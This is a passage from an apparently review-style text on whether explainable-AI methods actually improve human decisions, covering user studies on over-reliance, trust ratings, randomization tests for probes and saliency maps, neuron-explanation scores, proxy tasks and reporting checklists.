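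Other experiments found smaller benefits or none. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, and to 88.5% when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The review counts the second increase as no added benefit. When the explanations led the surgeons to change a decision, the change was wrong 31% of the time.

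In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% with AI predictions alone to 82.7% with explanations added. With explanations, 34 of them did better, 20 did worse and 22 did equally well. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, explanations made no clear difference to how accurately clinicians diagnosed genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. With explanations, the clinicians' confidence rose more after correct predictions and fell more after wrong ones, but these estimates were very uncertain.

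In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, the accuracy of three radiologists rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they read scans with Grad-CAM maps. However, they always read the same scans without maps first, so some of the gain may have come from seeing the scans a second time.

The best type of explanation also seems to depend on the viewer. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes a study by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists were more accurate with explanations based on features of the individual image than with typical examples. On ImageNet, laypeople did better with similar photographs than with heatmaps.

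Explanations may be least helpful when the AI has a bias that the clinician doesn't suspect. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they used a biased AI with explanations. The explanations did not help them recognize the bias, just as SmoothGrad maps did not lead participants to reject the faulty models in the planted-fault study. The fall in accuracy doesn't show that the explanations did harm, since a biased AI can mislead people without them.

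## When do trust and preference fail to track good decisions?

In the food study, people trusted the AI more when it gave the type of explanation that left them worse at catching its errors. A trust rating measures someone's overall attitude to a system, whereas good decisions depend on accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. An explanation can raise trust without improving people's decisions, and experiments with several kinds of explanation suggest this is common.

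### Telling good advice from bad

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, sort decisions as follows:

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepts the advice | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Person rejects the advice | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance, if the person corrects the error |

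Suppose an AI answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Without an explanation, a person accepts 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Adding an explanation makes the AI more convincing and raises both rates by 10 percentage points.

| | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Person's correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanation | 56 | 8 | 56 + 12 = 68 |
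| With explanation | 64 | 10 | 64 + 10 = 74 |

The person now accepts 74 answers instead of 64 and would probably report more trust. Accuracy also rises, from 68% to 74%. But the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 30 points, so the person is no better at telling good advice from bad. In general, if the AI is right with probability $a$ and both rates rise by $\delta$, accuracy changes by

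$$a\delta - (1-a)\delta = (2a-1)\,\delta.$$

The gain comes entirely from the AI being right more often than wrong. If the AI were right 40% of the time, the same explanation would lower accuracy by 2 points. With the better AI, someone could score 80% by accepting every answer without reading any explanation.

Over-reliance rates also need a comparison with chance. On a yes-or-no question, people guessing at random would agree with about half of the AI's wrong answers, so a rate of 50% doesn't show that anyone trusted the AI.

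The table judges each decision by how it turned out, which can be unfair to the person. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the person cannot check its answers, accepting them all is sensible, but the table counts every error as over-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore proposes separate terms, outcome-graded and strategy-graded reliance.

### When the team has a chance of beating the AI

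Many experiments have found that people decide better with an AI that explains itself than they do alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in these experiments the AI alone would usually have done better still. Three of their examples are:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (accuracy) | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
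| Predicting income category (accuracy) | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting house prices (average error) | $331,000 | $200,000 | $232,000 |

When the AI is this much better than the person, anything that makes people follow it more often improves their results. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law school admission test. People earned a bonus for judging more than 90% of the reviews correctly, which they could not do by always following the AI, because it was right 84% of the time.

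This time the teams beat the AI. On the beer reviews, people alone got 82% right, and people who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence got 89%. People who also saw an explanation, which highlighted the words that had influenced the AI most, got 88%. With about 100 people per group and little variation within groups, the explanation is unlikely to have improved accuracy by more than one percentage point. Explanations made no significant difference on the other two tasks either.

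On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer raised people's accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, much as in the made-up example. On the book reviews, however, explanations helped people when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly on their own, so they may have noticed the AI's errors and become more skeptical.

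The group also tested explanations that a person had written or selected. When the AI was unsure, these included reasons for a second answer as well. On the beer reviews, 70% of people who saw these explanations found the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. On the logic questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. But accuracy did not rise significantly on either task.

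The logic questions are also relevant to explanations written by language models. The researchers wrote a plausible argument for every answer option, including the wrong ones, so the AI's recommendation always came with a fluent justification. A language model can also write a plausible argument for a wrong answer, but the evidence is only indirect because people wrote the arguments used here.

### Understanding a model without catching its mistakes

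In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people overlook fewer of a model's errors when they can see exactly how it works. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple linear model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features of the apartment or all eight. Except for one unusual apartment, the predictions were the same in every group, so any difference in behavior came from how the researchers presented the model.

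People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's estimates. But on ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. The model alone was more accurate than the people using it, so they would have done better to follow it more closely.

The researchers then added a fictitious apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the number of bedrooms relative to bathrooms, so its estimate was far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices had the same result.

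This is stronger evidence against proxy tasks than the reversal of preferences in the food study, because the same people did both the proxy task and the decision task, and the researchers assigned the presentations at random. A presentation that made the model easier to predict did not help people use it, and displaying the formula made a serious error harder to catch.

Too much information may explain why people who saw the model's formula were worse at correcting its errors. In the fourth experiment, a note pointed out the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. In the third, people estimated every price before they saw the model, and those who saw the formula corrected its errors better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. The first two experiments also asked everyone to predict the model's output before estimating the price,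 which may itself have drawn attention away from the apartment.

People's stated confidence in a model was a poor guide to how closely they followed it. In the first experiment, they were 0.25 points more confident, on a five-point scale, in the transparent two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they followed both equally closely. The difference in confidence did not recur in the second experiment, so it may have been due to chance.

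### An explanation that hides the problem

People can also trust a model because its explanation leaves out information that would make them distrust it. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a model that used race and gender to predict which defendants would flee or commit another crime if released on bail. They then wrote three sets of simple rules that each reproduced at least 97% of the model's predictions. They showed 41 law students either the model itself or one set of rules, and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

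| What the student saw | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|
| The model itself | 9.1% |
| Rules with race, gender and criminal history | 10% |
| Rules with none of these | 70% |
| Rules with criminal history but not race or gender | 88% |

"Criminal history" here means earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court, two features that the students had considered relevant but the model did not use.

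Rules can match a model's predictions without using the same features because features are often correlated. If a harmless feature always had the same value as a forbidden one, rules based on the harmless feature would make the same prediction for every defendant as a model that used the forbidden one.

There were only about ten students per group, so the percentages are rough, but the gap between 9.1% and 88% is far too large to be due to chance. The study measured willingness to deploy a model rather than the quality of decisions, because the students made no bail decisions. Still, it clearly shows that their trust depended on the explanation rather than the model. Bansal and colleagues cite research in which explanations misled even data scientists into trusting models too much when deciding whether to deploy them.

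### Three accounts of over-reliance

Researchers have proposed several reasons why explanations so often fail to protect people from bad advice:

- **Effort.** Checking every explanation is tiring, so people form a general opinion of the AI and act on that.
- **Signal.** People take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, whatever it contains.
- **Verifiability.** Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer but give people no way to check whether the answer is right.

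The effort account predicts that people will catch more errors if something makes them think. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this with 199 people, who looked at a photograph of a meal, had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, in which they had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. The table shows the results for finding the ingredient.

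| | No AI | Explanation shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy, so people must have rejected more good advice too. A rough calculation from the averages puts acceptance of right answers at

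$$\frac{0.56 - 0.25 \times 0.08}{0.75} = 0.72 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.57 - 0.25 \times 0.27}{0.75} = 0.67.$$

Acceptance of the AI's advice fell by about 5 points when the AI was right and by 16 points when it was wrong. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 8 points to 19, so people became better at telling good advice from bad.

This only partly supports the effort account. Even with cognitive forcing, people did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than people without any AI. The benefit may also have come from having time to form an opinion first, rather than from reading the explanation more carefully. No group reported in the paper had cognitive forcing without explanations, so the experiment can't separate these two causes.

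In this study, too, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to accept its wrong ingredient choices, but no more likely to accept its right ones. People who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong. The paper describes a trade-off in which people liked the most effective designs least. That conclusion rests mainly on these correlations, because average trust and preference did not differ significantly between the forcing designs and the ordinary explanations, although people rated the forcing designs as more complex.

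The signal account fits the finding that explanations tend to increase acceptance overall. Fok and Weld also cite a study in which explanations raised trust regardless of their quality. But content clearly matters in some cases, since the law students rejected the model when the rules mentioned race and gender.

### What happens when checking is cheap

Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so an explanation should reduce over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone. They doubt that most earlier studies met this condition. For example, adding up the calories in a list of ingredients takes about as much effort as guessing them from a photograph of the food.

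They tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits from a maze was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation highlighted the path to that exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it could see the error.

In the first experiment, the explanations reduced over-reliance in the hardest mazes (50 × 50 squares) but made no clear difference in the 10 × 10 and 25 × 25 mazes. The researchers had expected this for the small mazes, which people could easily solve themselves, but not for the medium ones. In later experiments, over-reliance fell further when the explanation was easier to follow, for example a highlighted path instead of a written list of turns. It also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

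These results count against the idea that people simply defer to any explanation or are unwilling to think. They also show that being able to check an answer is not enough on its own, since the highlighted path revealed errors just as reliably in the smaller mazes. People need both a way to check the answer and a reason to do so. However, the mazes made errors unusually easy to spot, because a wrong path visibly ran through a wall. An explanation for a wrong medical diagnosis rarely reveals the error so clearly.

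Fok and Weld found a similar pattern in 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of them, they judged that the explanation did not let people verify the answer, and they could not credit any of these explanations with helping the team outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. In the other five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and the team outperformed both. These included mazes and questions where the AI quoted a trusted text containing the answer.

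Such a perfect split deserves some caution. Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and they acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. One of the five successes was a trivia study, apparently the same one that Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed as a case where the AI alone did better.

Still, the account fits the finding that saliency maps help most when viewers can judge the highlighted spot for themselves. Fok and Weld conclude that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves individual decisions. They limit this claim to decisions people make with an AI's advice and accept that faithful explanations may be useful for debugging.

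### Results from hundreds of experiments

The results of a single experiment depend heavily on the task, so it helps to combine experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). They measured differences with Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

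| People with AI, compared with | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 |
| The better of person or AI alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, decision tasks only | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, where the person was better | 0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was better | −0.54 |

The last two rows suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In one study cited there, the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still less accurate than the AI alone. When classifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

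Vaccaro and colleagues found that whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. They suggest that researchers focus less on explanations and more on how people and AI divide the work. That goes somewhat too far, because an average over all explanations could hide a benefit from the few that let people check an answer. They suspect that explanations work differently with different types of AI, but had too few studies to test this.

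In *AutoAnalysis*, the same researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) analyzed 1,955 results from 420 papers on experiments with generative AI, including language models. People with AI again did better than people alone ($g = 0.53$) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone ($g = -0.35$), although only 171 results allowed the second comparison.

This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone ($p = .002$). Blindly accepting the AI's answers can also produce such gains, so the finding is weaker support for explanations written by language models than it appears. The authors report no such association when the comparison is with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. They also call the analysis exploratory, since studies with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted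 the data, and the authors checked only 30 papers at each stage.

### What ratings are good for

Ratings can still help predict whether people will use a system. Buçinca and colleagues suggested in the food study that trust and preference may indicate whether people intend to pay attention to an AI and follow its recommendations. A design that catches many errors is useless if people switch it off. The higher complexity ratings for cognitive forcing are a reason to worry that people may not use those designs, even though they don't show that the designs work badly.

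What people are willing to pay for an explanation may be more informative than a trust score. In the last maze experiment, people valued explanations more when they were easier to understand and when the mazes were harder. In the other experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance most under these same conditions.

Comments can reveal what confuses people or what they object to. The law students' written reasons showed that their answers depended mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules. In a pilot study by Bansal and colleagues, people complained that the highlighted words did not seem to match the AI's behavior, so the researchers added the human-made explanations to the main experiment.

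## Which tests should an explanation pass before people rely on it?

Since neither trust ratings nor automatic scores show that an explanation is correct or useful, several groups have proposed stricter tests, which a developer can apply in order. The developer first states a claim that could be false, then checks whether networks that have learned nothing would support it equally well, tests people on the task the explanation is for, and reports enough detail for others to repeat the work. If an explanation fails an early step, the developer can skip the expensive experiment with people.

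### Stating a claim that could be false

Many attribution methods have no defined question to answer. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) give LIME as an example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. Its developers did not define which features it should highlight, so whatever it highlights is important by definition, and no experiment can show otherwise.

A problem with two features shows why the exact claim matters. Let $Y$ be the quantity to predict, let $X_2$ be noise that has nothing to do with $Y$, and let $X_1 = Y - X_2$. The best model simply adds the features, because

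$$f(X_1, X_2) = X_1 + X_2 = Y.$$

Suppose that $Y = 1$ and $X_2 = 4$, so $X_1 = -3$. Gradient times input then gives $(-3, 4)$. The larger score goes to $X_2$, although $X_2$ alone contains no information about $Y$. The model uses $X_2$ to remove noise from $X_1$, which makes $X_2$ a suppressor variable. In a medical example from Haufe and colleagues, a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure changes with age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret a reading. Lighting can also be a suppressor variable in photographs.

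Whether the high score for $X_2$ is correct depends on the claim:

| Claim about $X_2$ | Is it true? |
|---|---|
| The output changes if someone edits $X_2$ and leaves $X_1$ alone | Yes, setting $X_2$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to −3 |
| $X_2$ is statistically associated with the target | No |
| Changing $X_2$ in the real world would change the target | No |

Pixel-removal tests support only the first claim. Deleting $X_2$ ruins the prediction, so its high score would pass these tests as faithful. Haufe and colleagues therefore reject such tests as proof that an explanation is correct. They propose a minimum requirement, the statistical association property, under which a method may give a feature a nonzero attribution only if the feature is associated with the target. The gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, LIME and SHAP all violate it.

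They consider this requirement necessary for all common uses of attributions, including debugging. That goes too far, because a developer who removed $X_2$ as irrelevant would break the model. The requirement also fails for features that work only in combination. Suppose a light is on when exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, independently of the other. The position of one switch gives no information about the light, so the requirement forces both attributions to be zero, even though the two switches together determine whether the light is on.

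The requirement is more useful as a warning to auditors. If a hiring model gives weight to gender, it may be using gender to predict performance, or it may be correcting another feature that gender distorts. Auditors cannot tell which from the attribution without knowing how the data were generated.

Haufe and colleagues want developers to ask users what they need to know and turn the answer into a formal problem before designing a method. They would then have developers analyze the method mathematically and test it on data with known answers, leaving robustness and other secondary qualities for last. The Pattern method, which fits this approach, relates a linear model to each feature separately and correctly assigns no importance to $X_2$. The group concedes that no proof can show that the formal problem matches what users wanted to know, so users have to help define it.

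### Comparing the result with randomized networks

A precise claim can still be an artifact of the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for chance findings, so some seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

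The paper recommends running the whole analysis on randomized networks as well. The researcher chooses a statistic $T$ that measures how well the explanation fits, computes it for the trained network and then for $B$ randomized ones. The $p$-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1},$$

where $\#$ counts the randomized networks that do at least as well as the trained one. If 3 of 99 do so, the $p$-value is $(3+1)/(99+1) = 0.04$. The added 1 counts the trained network itself, which would be just one more draw if training had made no difference.

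The randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues measure whether a map changes, but an explanation can change completely and remain just as convincing. This test therefore measures whether random networks yield equally good results.

With 20 randomized networks, the smallest possible $p$-value is $1/21$, or 0.048, which is low enough for a single comparison. But if a researcher tests 12 layers and applies a standard correction, the $p$-value must be at most $0.05/12$, which requires at least 239 randomized networks. The paper argues that the amount of computation is manageable because nobody has to retrain the original network, and some types of randomization take only a single pass through it.

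#### What happened to probes

The paper applied the test to probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's internal activations. Researchers often take an accurate probe as evidence that the network has learned the property. The table shows results for two language models, each compared with 100 randomized versions.

| Property | Language model | Compared with a simple baseline | Compared with randomized networks |
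|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | BERT | Every layer much better | No layer significantly better |
| Parts of speech | BERT | Better | Only the middle layers significantly better |
| Location of places | Pythia-160m | Much better | Final layers significantly better |

Random layers do well because much of the information is already in the input. In the test on locations, the researchers randomized the layers but kept the trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude, and about 38% was still readable after the last random layer. The other layers therefore contribute only what the trained network adds beyond this baseline.

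A probe that fails this test may still be accurate, but its accuracy is not evidence that the trained layers computed the property. The result for film reviews does not prove that BERT's layers contribute nothing, since their advantage over random layers tended to grow toward the top of the network.

#### Sparse autoencoders

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which decompose a network's activations into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature has a recognizable meaning, and they use automated scores to measure, for example, how well a language model can predict a feature's activity from a short description. Heap and colleagues found that such scores did not distinguish trained transformers from random ones (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025).

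One possible reason is that random layers pass on patterns in the text, as they did for parts of speech. A feature that responds to a particular word is easy to describe even if the network has learned nothing. A high score alone therefore cannot show that training produced the features, though the features of trained networks may still be meaningful.

#### Choosing the statistic and the comparison

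For saliency maps, the choice of $T$ requires care. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests using the correlation between attributions and the actual effects of changing the input as $T$. But a method perfectly faithful to every network would have a correlation of 1 for the trained network and for all 99 randomized ones, so its $p$-value would be $(99+1)/100 = 1$. This would mean only that the trained network is no easier to explain than a random one, which is no reason to reject the method.

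The statistic has to match the claim. If the claim is that a network relies on a hospital tag, $T$ could be the drop in the network's output when someone edits out the tag. It would then be useful to compare the network with ones trained on X-rays without informative tags, rather than with ones that have random weights. Testing other claims requires other comparisons, such as with networks that have one block of layers reset or networks trained on shuffled labels.

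Even when no random network matches a result, it may be only one of several explanations that fit. The paper illustrates this with a network in which two units, $A$ and $B$, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit changes nothing as long as the other stays on, so $A$ alone and $B$ alone seem to explain the output equally well.

Researchers can distinguish these explanations with a different intervention. If the input is 0 and a researcher forces $A$ to 1, the output becomes 1, which contradicts the explanation based on $B$ alone. Forcing $B$ to 1 rules out the explanation based on $A$ alone, so only the explanation with both units fits the results. In large networks, researchers may not know which intervention would distinguish the candidates, in which case the paper recommends reporting every explanation that fits instead of picking one.

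### Testing the score

These comparisons assume that the score distinguishes good explanations from bad ones. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested this assumption for short descriptions of single neurons, such as "responds to pets". To evaluate a description, researchers commonly show people the images that activate the neuron most and ask whether the description fits.

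One example tests descriptions of a neuron on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron responds only to the dogs and the cat, so "pet" is the correct description. Recall is the share of activating pictures that fit the description, and precision is the share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron by the number that do at least one.

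| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Showing people only the most activating images measures recall, so an overly broad explanation like "animal" scores as well as "pet". Precision alone cannot distinguish "pet" from overly narrow explanations like "dog" or "cat".

The group turned this into two checks. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases. Only five of 18 scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve.

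These checks don't change the network, so they show whether a score responds to errors in the description, but not whether a random network would do equally well. Developers could test localization scores for saliency maps in a similar way. For example, a map's score in the pointing game would stay the same if someone highlighted most of the background, as long as the brightest point didn't move.

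### Matching the human task to the use

A claim that passes these tests may still be useless to the person who has to act on it. That person's needs depend on the task. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with investment experience to rate how important 12 qualities of an explanation are for different uses. The table gives the two groups' combined average ratings, out of 5, for four of the qualities and three of the uses.

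| Quality | Learning what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the AI | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |

An auditor needs a complete account and can tolerate a complicated one, whereas someone making a decision mainly needs to know when the AI is unsure. These are opinions about imagined situations, and what people prefer may not be what helps them, but the opinions are a reasonable basis for choosing what to test.

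For decision support, Liao and colleagues suggest a proxy task that tests whether people can tell from an explanation that a prediction is uncertain. Asking people to predict the AI's output doesn't measure this. Liao and colleagues describe their suggestion as speculation and consider the design of good proxy tasks an open question.

Even a study of a real application can mislead if its design is too simple. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe and colleagues (2022) repeated an earlier experiment on detecting fraud in online shopping, but removed simplifying assumptions that had made it differ from the setting where people would use the system. They reached drastically different conclusions and found no evidence that the explanations they tested added anything useful. The new result applies to those methods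 and that task, but it shows that a study needs realistic data, users and measures of success as well as a realistic subject.

### Simulated users

Experiments with people are slow, so developers can first train a program to stand in for the participant. The program receives what a person would see, such as the input and its saliency map, and learns to give the answer the task requires. If it does better with the map than without it, the map contains useful information. This lets developers compare many methods before recruiting anyone.

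People may still be unable to use the information in an explanation. In the experiment by Chandrasekaran and colleagues, Grad-CAM maps helped a small neural network predict a model's failures but gave people no significant benefit. A program trained on thousands of examples can pick up patterns that people would miss.

A negative result from a simulated user is somewhat more informative than a positive one, but it is not conclusive. If a well-trained program extracts nothing useful from the maps, the maps alone probably do not reveal the answer. However, a radiologist may recognize that a highlighted spot is a rib, which the program could not do unless it had been trained to. Simulated users are therefore best for choosing which explanations to test on people first, and they cannot replace those tests.

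### The cost of realism and the case for proxies

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists expense and low statistical power as the main drawbacks of studies on real applications. A rough calculation shows how large such studies need to be. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in accuracy from 70% to 75%, at the usual 5% significance level, each group has to make about

$$\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.70 \times 0.30 + 0.75 \times 0.25)}{0.05^2} \approx 1{,}250$$

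decisions. If each radiologist reads 100 scans, that means at least 13 radiologists per group, and more if some are much better than others.

Over-reliance is even harder to measure because it can occur only when the AI is wrong. Detecting a drop from 40% to 30% in the acceptance of wrong advice takes about 350 wrong recommendations per group. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, each group needs about 3,500 decisions. Researchers can include more errors, but people may then learn to distrust the AI more than they would in practice.

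Proxy tests are unavoidable, especially for early versions of a method, because developers could test very few changes to a heatmap if each one required a clinical experiment. A proxy test is also enough to reject a method for some purposes. For instance, developers can establish without radiologists that a map which ignores the upper layers cannot explain the choice between two classes.

Using a proxy to approve an explanation requires more evidence. A proxy is validated for a particular use if it has correctly predicted which explanations improve the real decisions, including explanations not used to design it. The comparison should include good explanations and bad ones, such as an edge detector's output, and enough of them that a correct ranking is unlikely to be luck. A proxy that ranked explanations at random would order three correctly one time in six, but five only one time in 120.

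A proxy task's validation holds only for similar users, tasks and error rates. In the food experiment, the better type of explanation depended on the AI's error rate, so a proxy validated with one AI could lead people to choose the wrong type for a more accurate AI. The usual evidence for saliency maps does not meet this standard. Colin and colleagues, for example, compared the deletion scores of six methods with how well people predicted a network's answers, but predicting answers is also a proxy task.

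### Reporting enough to repeat the result

Other researchers can check a result only if they know how its authors obtained it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposes a checklist of ten items:

| What to report | Details |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output explained; what counts as a feature and how the map is displayed; the baseline |
| The method | How it represents absent features; the path or sampling scheme; which axioms it satisfies; approximation error and random seeds |
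| The evidence | Randomization tests; scores for faithfulness and stability; known weaknesses that apply |

These details also help when two methods disagree. The survey advises researchers to check first that both methods explain the same output and score the same kind of feature, then to compare the baselines and how each method treats absent features, and to measure the approximation error. The disagreement counts as substantive only if all of these match. The first check would resolve many apparent conflicts between saliency maps, because one map scores pixels and the other scores regions.

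The survey's sample report for Integrated Gradients on a ResNet-50 shows how brief the answers can be. It states that the map explains the predicted class's logit, uses a blurred image as the baseline and averages over 200 steps, with an error below 1% compared with 2,000 steps. It also lists an insertion score of 0.74 and a pass on cascading randomization.

Two of these entries are not specific enough. Integrated Gradients can appear to pass or fail the randomization test depending on whether the researcher keeps the signs of the attributions, so "passed" means little without the similarity measure and the threshold. The sample report for a credit-risk model is better because it gives a cosine similarity below 0.1. The insertion score of 0.74 needs a comparison, such as the score of a random ranking on the same images.

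The checklist is presented as a proposal, not an established standard. None of its ten items requires a test with people, so a report could satisfy all of them even if the explanation had never helped anyone. For an explanation meant to support decisions, the report should also state who took part, what they had to decide, how often the AI was wrong, and how often people accepted its advice when it was right and when it was wrong.
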